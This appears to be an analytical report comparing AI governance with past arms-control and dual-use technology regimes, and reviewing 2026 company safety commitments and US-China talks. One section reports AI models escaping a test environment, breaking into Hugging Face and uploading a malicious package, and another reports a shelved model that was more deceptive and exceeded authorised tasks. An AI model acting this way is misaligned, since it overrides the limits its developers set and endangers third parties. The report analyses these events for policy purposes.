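Most of this system is now gone. The United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and from the 1987 treaty, which it accused Russia of violating, in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

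*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to avoid anything drastic for six months while they talked. That period ended in August without a replacement. According to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the old limits for another year but said the United States never answered. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. China has far fewer warheads than either country, so it has little reason to accept a limit that preserves their advantage.

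*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin was still calling for arms control talks with the US to begin. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. These statements are better than threats, but they don't limit any country's nuclear weapons.

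An AI agreement might not need to last forever to be useful. Nuclear arms control has declined, but it gave the superpowers decades of information about each other's arsenals and helped them make large cuts after the Cold War. Its decline is still a bad sign for any AI plan whose collapse would be dangerous, for example because better methods had meanwhile made superintelligence easy to build on the chips already available.

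### How far the comparison with AI holds

Experts disagree about whether nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. Scher and colleagues believe governments can draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research when they restrict AI research. They also point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many AI experts estimate. Others reject the comparison or large parts of it. Su and Jia called it a trap in 2025, and Yang argued in 2026 that AI resembles a pathogen more than a missile. Some contributors to the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues thought traditional arms control was poorly suited to AGI.

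The nuclear comparison works best for materials. Enriched uranium was so difficult to make that the main site for it took 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Advanced chips are similarly hard to make, which gives inspectors something to count. But limited access to chips mainly restricts who can train a model. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who stole a bomb design still had to find uranium or plutonium.

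Scarcity did not last in the nuclear case either. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but lower-grade ore was too common for anyone to control. Small teams later built centrifuges that enriched uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime methods, and inspectors have had to deal with easily hidden centrifuge plants ever since. AI methods have been improving much faster, so a limit based on chips will probably need revising much more often than one based on uranium.

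Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead the development of AI. This makes an AI agreement harder, because governments would have to restrain companies that serve more than a billion people and can spend heavily on lobbying. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that AI was already economically important when they wrote, whereas nuclear technology had no clear commercial value in the 1940s. But a government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a foreign rival, which is easier than persuading its armed forces to give up a weapon they already have.

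Nuclear tests were much easier to detect than training runs are. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days, even though many officials had opposed a detection programme because they were so sure of their lead. Training runs leave no fallout and are more like hidden enrichment plants, which governments have sometimes missed for years. AI progress is also easy to fake, as Belfield and Ruhl point out, citing the AI expert Missy Cummings. A successful bluff can push a rival to build faster, as Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles did.

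Zaidi and Dafoe describe a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that may matter more to whether an agreement lasts. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Two countries with equally good AI might each still expect large military and economic gains from getting ahead. If so, parity would do less to stabilize an AI agreement than it did to stabilize the 1972 limits.

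A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it, but a superintelligence might act against the people who built it. This should make cooperation easier, because each country has a selfish reason not to build an AI it can't control. But the danger is harder to recognise than that of nuclear weapons. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while much of the case that AI will escape control still depends on theory and on incidents that have done comparatively little damage.

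In 1942 Teller worried that a single atomic bomb might set off a reaction in the air or oceans that would destroy the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously, and the team's calculations convinced its members that it could not happen. They were right, but they badly wanted the bomb to be possible, and wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. In 1954 American scientists made a serious mistake in a related calculation, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. Ord concludes that the 1942 team should have had a second group check its reasoning independently and a third argue against going ahead. An AI developer deciding whether its next model is safe to build has the same conflict of interest, but it can ask outsiders to check its work.

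## Biological weapons, gene editing and other dual-use technologies

Some experts think the history of biology and chemistry is a better guide to AI than the history of nuclear weapons. Like AI, biology and chemistry developed mostly in universities and companies with civilian uses in mind, while governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret, for war. Yang, who compares AI to a pathogen, illustrates how easily models cross borders with the example of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Chinese models grew from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. That growth came from many separate developers, whom a hotline between two governments would not reach.

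Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that unrestricted AI development could cause human extinction, as nuclear or biological weapons might, but that limiting it would mean giving up economic benefits, as environmental rules can. Treaties on pollution are therefore worth studying alongside treaties on weapons.

The comparison with biology fits finished AI models better than it fits training. People can copy a finished model much as they can grow a microbe from a sample, but training still depends on scarce chips.

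### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon, whose administration saw little military use in biological weapons, ended the American programme in November 1969. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons that July, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but that the two superpowers cut both provisions.

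The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty's 189 members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

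A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and at least seven or eight plants could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Estimates in Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* put the workforce at between 25,000 and 60,000 people at its height. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989.

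Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI. They argue that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect the Soviet programme because it lacked verification, and conclude that an AI agreement will need robust inspections. But inspections might have missed the programme too, because banned biological work often looks the same as legitimate research, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review explains. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001 partly for this reason. Its ambassador said that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and American officials also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets.

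Detecting the programme did not end it either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he kept the officials who ran it. The two Western governments said it was still running that September. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

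Compliance is easier to verify for AI than for biological weapons, at least for now. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, and its owner can clean it before an inspection. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its chips can keep a record of their work. Enforcement is just as serious a problem for AI, because a government that catches its rival training a forbidden model still needs a way to make the rival stop.

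The Soviet Union broke the treaty for weapons of limited use, which is also discouraging because a country that cheated on an AGI agreement would gain far more. Wasil and colleagues repeat a claim that the Soviet Union prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead, and the aircraft-delivered weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

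Without inspections, honest countries also struggle to prove their honesty. After Nixon ended the American programme, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that it was continuing in secret. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that this deception may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Leitenberg later told Congress that, judging from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

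Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still arguing about verification more than fifty years after it was signed in 1972. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that by September they had five days of negotiations left in a four-year effort to agree on how to strengthen the convention. This long dispute is a reason to include inspections in an AI agreement from the start, although the superpowers might have signed nothing in 1972 if Britain had insisted on inspections.

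It's hard to say how much the convention has achieved, because most armies may not have wanted these weapons anyway. In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, warns that biological AI tools and synthetic biology could change this by producing organisms that become active only under certain conditions or die after a set time (NTI, 2025). If so, the convention will have to restrain governments that have more reason to cheat.

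AGI may follow the same path. A government has little reason to want an AI that might turn against it, so fear of losing control encourages restraint. As alignment improves, that fear will fade and governments will want AGI more, possibly before it is safe.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Companies that handle certain chemicals in large enough amounts must also file declarations and admit inspectors. A member can demand an inspection of another at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused cannot refuse, though a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can block it. No member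 requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon largely by its purpose. Inspectors can compare the type and quantity of a chemical with its owner's declared use. Chemical companies helped negotiate these rules, which protect their trade secrets. AI companies could help negotiate similar rules for reporting how they use their compute, though they would also have an interest in making the rules easy to satisfy.

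OPCW (2023) announced in July that the United States had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of these weapons across all the countries that declared them. The OPCW had 193 members, and only four countries were not members.

The treaty worked much less well in Syria. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), Bashar al-Assad's government joined in 2013 under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes. It then hid some of its weapons and went on using them. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia's Security Council vetoes protected it from stronger penalties. Members restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government had replaced Assad's. The following month, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs that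 Assad had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The United States also concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, a mild penalty for a great power.

The OPCW calls the Chemical Weapons Convention the most successful disarmament treaty to eliminate a whole class of weapons. That is accurate, but most of the countries that destroyed their stocks no longer had much use for them, and the treaty failed with a government that did. Inspections gave willing countries confidence that others were disarming too, which is valuable if AI development is a stag hunt, but they could not force an unwilling government to comply, as an agreement would have to in a prisoner's dilemma.

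Lewis doubts that negotiators know enough to write such rules for AI. An agreement on missile exports can limit range and payload, but nobody yet has a comparably durable measure of dangerous AI. This is a fair criticism of a fixed cap on training compute, which better methods would gradually make less effective. It is a weaker criticism of rules that members can update, as they can with the chemical treaty's lists.

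### Scientists who restrained themselves

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a new microbe might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Researchers held back for about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government made similar rules a condition of federal research funding in 1976, and later relaxed them as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared.

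*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study by Katja Grace that found parallels with AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. Supporters of an AI pause can point out that scientists stopped valuable research before anyone had been hurt. But that pause was short and covered only some experiments. Most of the researchers also worked at universities, where few investors were waiting for a product. An AI company that paused for seven months might lose its lead.

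The Asilomar participants focused on accidents and largely set aside biological weapons. Meanwhile, the secret Soviet weapons programme was trying to use the new molecular genetics to make pathogens more dangerous, and voluntary restraint among scientists who publish their work did nothing to stop it.

Asilomar offers a model for ending a pause. Finke surveyed several nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. A limit on AI without such conditions would be awkward, since most supporters expect to lift it one day. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. The biologists did something similar on a small scale when they stopped until they could meet and agree on safeguards. Finke warns that AI companies would work hard to satisfy any conditions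 for lifting a limit, whether or not the danger had passed.

Scientists later tried to prevent the use of gene editing to make babies. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a crime.

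Some people conclude that scientific norms fail because one person can break them. Others note that the person who broke this one was punished, few imitated him, and a government turned the norm into law. The second reading is more convincing for gene editing, where a breach harms a few children at a time and others can learn from it. It offers little reassurance about superintelligence, where the first serious breach might leave no chance to learn from it. The gene-editing norm may also face a harder test soon, because American start-ups had begun raising money for embryo-editing research by 2025.

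### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 members agreed to eliminate them and to help developing countries pay for the change. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined, and production of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 99%.

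The Montreal Protocol barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later from buying some products that contained them. A country that stayed out could therefore lose customers, and could lose more with each country that joined. An AI agreement could similarly let members sell advanced chips only to one another. That would put strong pressure on most countries to join, but less on China, which makes some of its own chips and is already subject to export controls.

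Companies could also sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to profit from them and came to support international limits. Some say the treaty succeeded because replacements were nearly ready. Others point out that companies had slowed their research when regulation looked unlikely and sped it up when limits approached, so the prospect of a treaty helped to create the replacements. If the second account is right, a limit on general-purpose AI might push money into safer, specialised systems. But a new refrigerant only has to cool a refrigerator, while no specialised system can replace one that people want because it can do nearly any intellectual work.

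An American government analysis estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country joined. Restraint was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did. Many American officials do not think the same is true of restraint on AI.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect because air samples could reveal it without factory inspections, as they had revealed nuclear tests. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

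### Two claims about restraint

| Case | Could others check compliance? | Did the parties want the forbidden thing? | How many actors? | Was there a substitute? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Hardly | The US did not; the Soviet military did | Few state programmes, many capable laboratories | Other weapons | A large secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | Well for declared stocks, poorly for hidden ones | Mostly not; Syria did | Eight states with declared stocks, thousands of chemical plants | Other weapons | Destruction of all declared stocks, but some hiding and use |
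| Recombinant DNA | Partly, through funders and colleagues | Yes, but they feared accidents | A small research community | Safer versions of the experiments | A short pause, then rules |
| Edited babies | Poorly before a birth | A few did | Many laboratories and clinics | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | A breach, then punishment and a new law |
| CFCs | Yes, through trade records and air samples | They wanted the products, not the chemicals | Few producers, very many users | Yes | A nearly complete phase-out |

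Valuable technologies have been restrained before, although people often claim that humanity cannot do this. Governments phased out CFCs, and researchers postponed some work on recombinant DNA, a much more valuable technology, until they had agreed on safeguards.

A narrower version of the claim holds, which is that no government in these cases gave up for long something it badly wanted, could not replace and could hide. The nearest exceptions are countries that could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, and several of them had an American promise of protection instead. Many governments and companies badly want AGI, and nothing else would do the same job. The best prospect for restraint is that large training runs are hard to hide, though that advantage will shrink as developers need fewer chips. Leaders might also stop wanting AGI if they came to believe nobody could control it.

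The evidence doesn't support the other claim, that a good treaty is enough. The chemical treaty has far better inspections than the biological one, but a determined government cheated on both. The Montreal Protocol at first required only half of what was needed, but it did better than either because members could profit from complying and could tighten the rules as the evidence grew. How well a treaty works depends heavily on what its members want. A treaty can also change what they want, as the Protocol's trade restrictions did for countries reluctant to give up CFCs.

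A treaty between states is also weaker if private groups can do the work it forbids. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention leaves such groups poorly governed as biotechnology becomes easier to use. A 2004 Security Council resolution partly fills the gap by requiring every state to control these groups through its own laws. An AI agreement would need a similar requirement for companies, and the need would grow as powerful models become cheaper to train.

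Rules on dual-use technology also have to avoid blocking its beneficial uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wants stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention but warns against restricting biotechnology so much that its benefits are lost. Lewis thinks that international agreements on AI are premature and that governments should amend existing weapons treaties for now. That could help stop people from designing pathogens with AI, but it would do little about an AI that escaped its developers' control, because no existing weapons treaty was written for that.

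### Collecting cases of restraint

A few famous cases can mislead, so Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, set out to collect many more. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought their development was inevitable. Maas had about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis.

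Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected that some of these technologies may have failed for ordinary technical, economic or military reasons. For example, early electric cars supposedly lost to petrol cars partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine, but Gietelink Oldenziel thought poor batteries were a much more likely explanation, since the energy batteries could store for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

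If most of the 160 technologies were ones that nobody badly wanted, the list provides little evidence about AGI, however long it gets. It also needs to be compared with technologies that people tried and failed to restrain. A better study would record who wanted each technology, how much they expected to gain, and what they wrote at the time about why they stopped.

There is a bias in the other direction too. A technology that people abandon early tends to look worthless afterwards, because nobody did the work that might have made it useful. Batteries, for example, might have improved sooner if more companies had been selling electric cars. Some successful restraint also leaves few records, especially when a government quietly decides against developing a weapon.

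Even a biased collection can show that people are often wrong to call a technology inevitable, but we can't use it to estimate how likely restraint is for AGI, which already has rich companies and powerful governments behind it. CFCs are a more useful precedent in that respect than most abandoned technologies, because a large industry was already selling them when governments decided to phase them out.

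## What AI companies and governments have done so far

If competition makes AI less safe, we would expect companies to weaken their safety promises as rivals catch up. We would also expect some rivals to have made concessions together by now if they can cooperate. There are clear examples of companies weakening their promises as rivals caught up since 2018, and a few modest examples of joint concessions, but almost every episode has another plausible explanation.

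### Promises that came due

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it feared a race in the last stage of AGI development, with too little time for safety precautions. OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives.

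It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the principles the company published that April omit the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This responds to the danger of one winner, but it does not give anyone more time to make the technology safe.

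Opponents of racing can say that OpenAI let the promise lapse just as it began to matter. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 would think the leading project had already met the two-year condition. But the promise was always hard to apply, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and a company that considers itself the most careful will rarely decide that a rival qualifies. OpenAI also may not have meant to abandon the promise, since a new statement of principles need not repeat everything in an old one.

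Anthropic changed its position more openly. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

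This is the best evidence so far that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The organisers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic cite the decision. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless.

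Someone who favours competing could reply that the original pledge was a mistake, and that withdrawing such a pledge early is more honest than breaking it later. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They may be right, but a company that simply did not want to slow down would give the same reason.

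A promise to pause also requires nothing of a company until it gets close to the threshold, so Anthropic might have been tempted to revise its promise in 2026 even without rivals. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as an improvement that keeps what had worked and makes its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review, which help outsiders judge the danger but are a weaker assurance than a promise to stop. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, and a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely much on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite every few weeks.

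### The summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits of their tests. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers download Python code. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) presents both incidents as consequences of companies racing to train and release better models.

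That explanation is plausible, since a company in a hurry may build its test environments badly or watch them too little. The victim noticed the break-in first, which is not a good sign. But these incidents happened because the companies were testing what their models could do. A developer that never tested a model for hacking would have had no such accident, and might have sold the model to the public. Capable models may also be very hard to contain, even for a company that takes its time. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare how carefully hurried and unhurried developers prepare the same kind of test.

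Most of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expected an accident to encourage cooperation, and the incidents did so to some extent. Employees of rival companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, and Amodei wrote in an essay that the attacks by OpenAI's agents were one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Neither document required anyone to slow down.

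Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

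OpenAI made this decision in the middle of a close race, so people who trust companies to restrain themselves can cite it. But OpenAI's commercial interests favoured holding the model back, as did public safety. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially for businesses that give it access to their systems, and another public attack so soon after July would have been very damaging. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. A model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

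The day after the Reuters report, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it less flatteringly as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord shows that six competitors can sign the same list of precautions when the president asks, but not that they would accept precautions that hurt them. Trump dislikes the idea of a slowdown, so he had good reason to offer them a mild list.

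### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

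Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators and began in October, and OpenAI did something similar a month later. This is what Amodei's Race to the Top predicts, but OpenAI may have been responding to the embarrassment of the summer or to the White House, whose accord, as Amodei himself points out, had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. OpenAI had also probably begun negotiating with four organisations before Anthropic's October announcement, although not necessarily before Amodei's September promise.

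METR now works inside two of the closest rivals in AI. It can't pass one company's secrets to the other, but it could eventually tell both of them, and the public, whether they meet similar standards. A verified slowdown would need similar checks on a larger scale. But METR works there with each company's permission and can't make either of them stop.

### The November statement and the six-week delay

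The November statement against Anthropic shows that a reputation for safety can also be a liability. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) reports that the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A safety researcher might sign because Anthropic is moving too fast, and an accelerationist because its warnings seem hypocritical. The statement is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but little can be inferred from it about what the signatories want the company to do.

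Amodei's essay of 30 November reads partly as a reply. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes but thinks that its record supports its strategy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

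The delay was one of several measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may be a larger sacrifice than the delay.

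Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits.

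The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model of AI progress to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive. Their results and Lifland's are below.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
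| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| A 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
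| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposes making the longer wait a legal requirement. Even that would add much less time than the extra year or two he hoped pacing would provide. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their broad agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

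These figures measure only time, which was just part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the benefit could be far larger than two or three days suggest. Still, the comparison shows that a company can give up a large part of its lead over competitors and barely slow down the field. Amodei and Lifland could both rightly cite the delay, Amodei as proof that a leading company will sacrifice part of its lead for safety, and Lifland as proof that such sacrifices are much too small without an agreement with China.

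Anthropic may have had other motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of the delay came out twelve days after a damaging statement about its safety. But the pretraining run was due in November, so the company may well have decided to postpone it before the statement appeared. Developers also miss schedules for ordinary technical reasons, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready on time.

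Although the November delay seems to contradict what the company said in February about acting alone, it didn't restore the promise about the future that the company withdrew then, because the company could reverse the delay at any time. A voluntary delay may improve safety, but rivals can't rely on it when they make their own plans.

### The cryptography statement

In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic acted together. On 1 December, Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made advances in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Both companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) then reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research and leave any further work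 to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The companies replied on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

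This is an example of two fierce competitors handling a dangerous capability in the same way, which supporters of cooperation say is possible. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Only two companies were involved, both were American, and each would suffer if encryption failed. Neither had to delay a product to keep the findings secret. The only request they did not publicly accept was the one that resembled a slowdown. They may have issued a joint statement partly because two companies can resist an intelligence agency more easily than one.

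A pause might not have been wise either. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The agency also had mixed motives, since it both protects American codes and breaks other countries' codes. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses, an American pause would mostly delay the repairs.

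### From Bletchley to Washington

Governments began discussing advanced AI together at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that countries should work together on the risks. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

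The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that same month. Brookings found that the talks stalled partly because the two sides had sent different kinds of people. By February 2025, enthusiasm for international safety agreements had faded, and at a summit in Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement that China signed.

Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026, a year in which they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the Washington meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House published the results late on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit. The two governments agreed on two things:

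- a dialogue in which they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November;
- a communication channel for AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the first item the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House used its name because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the two countries agreed to discuss AI that surpasses the best humans.

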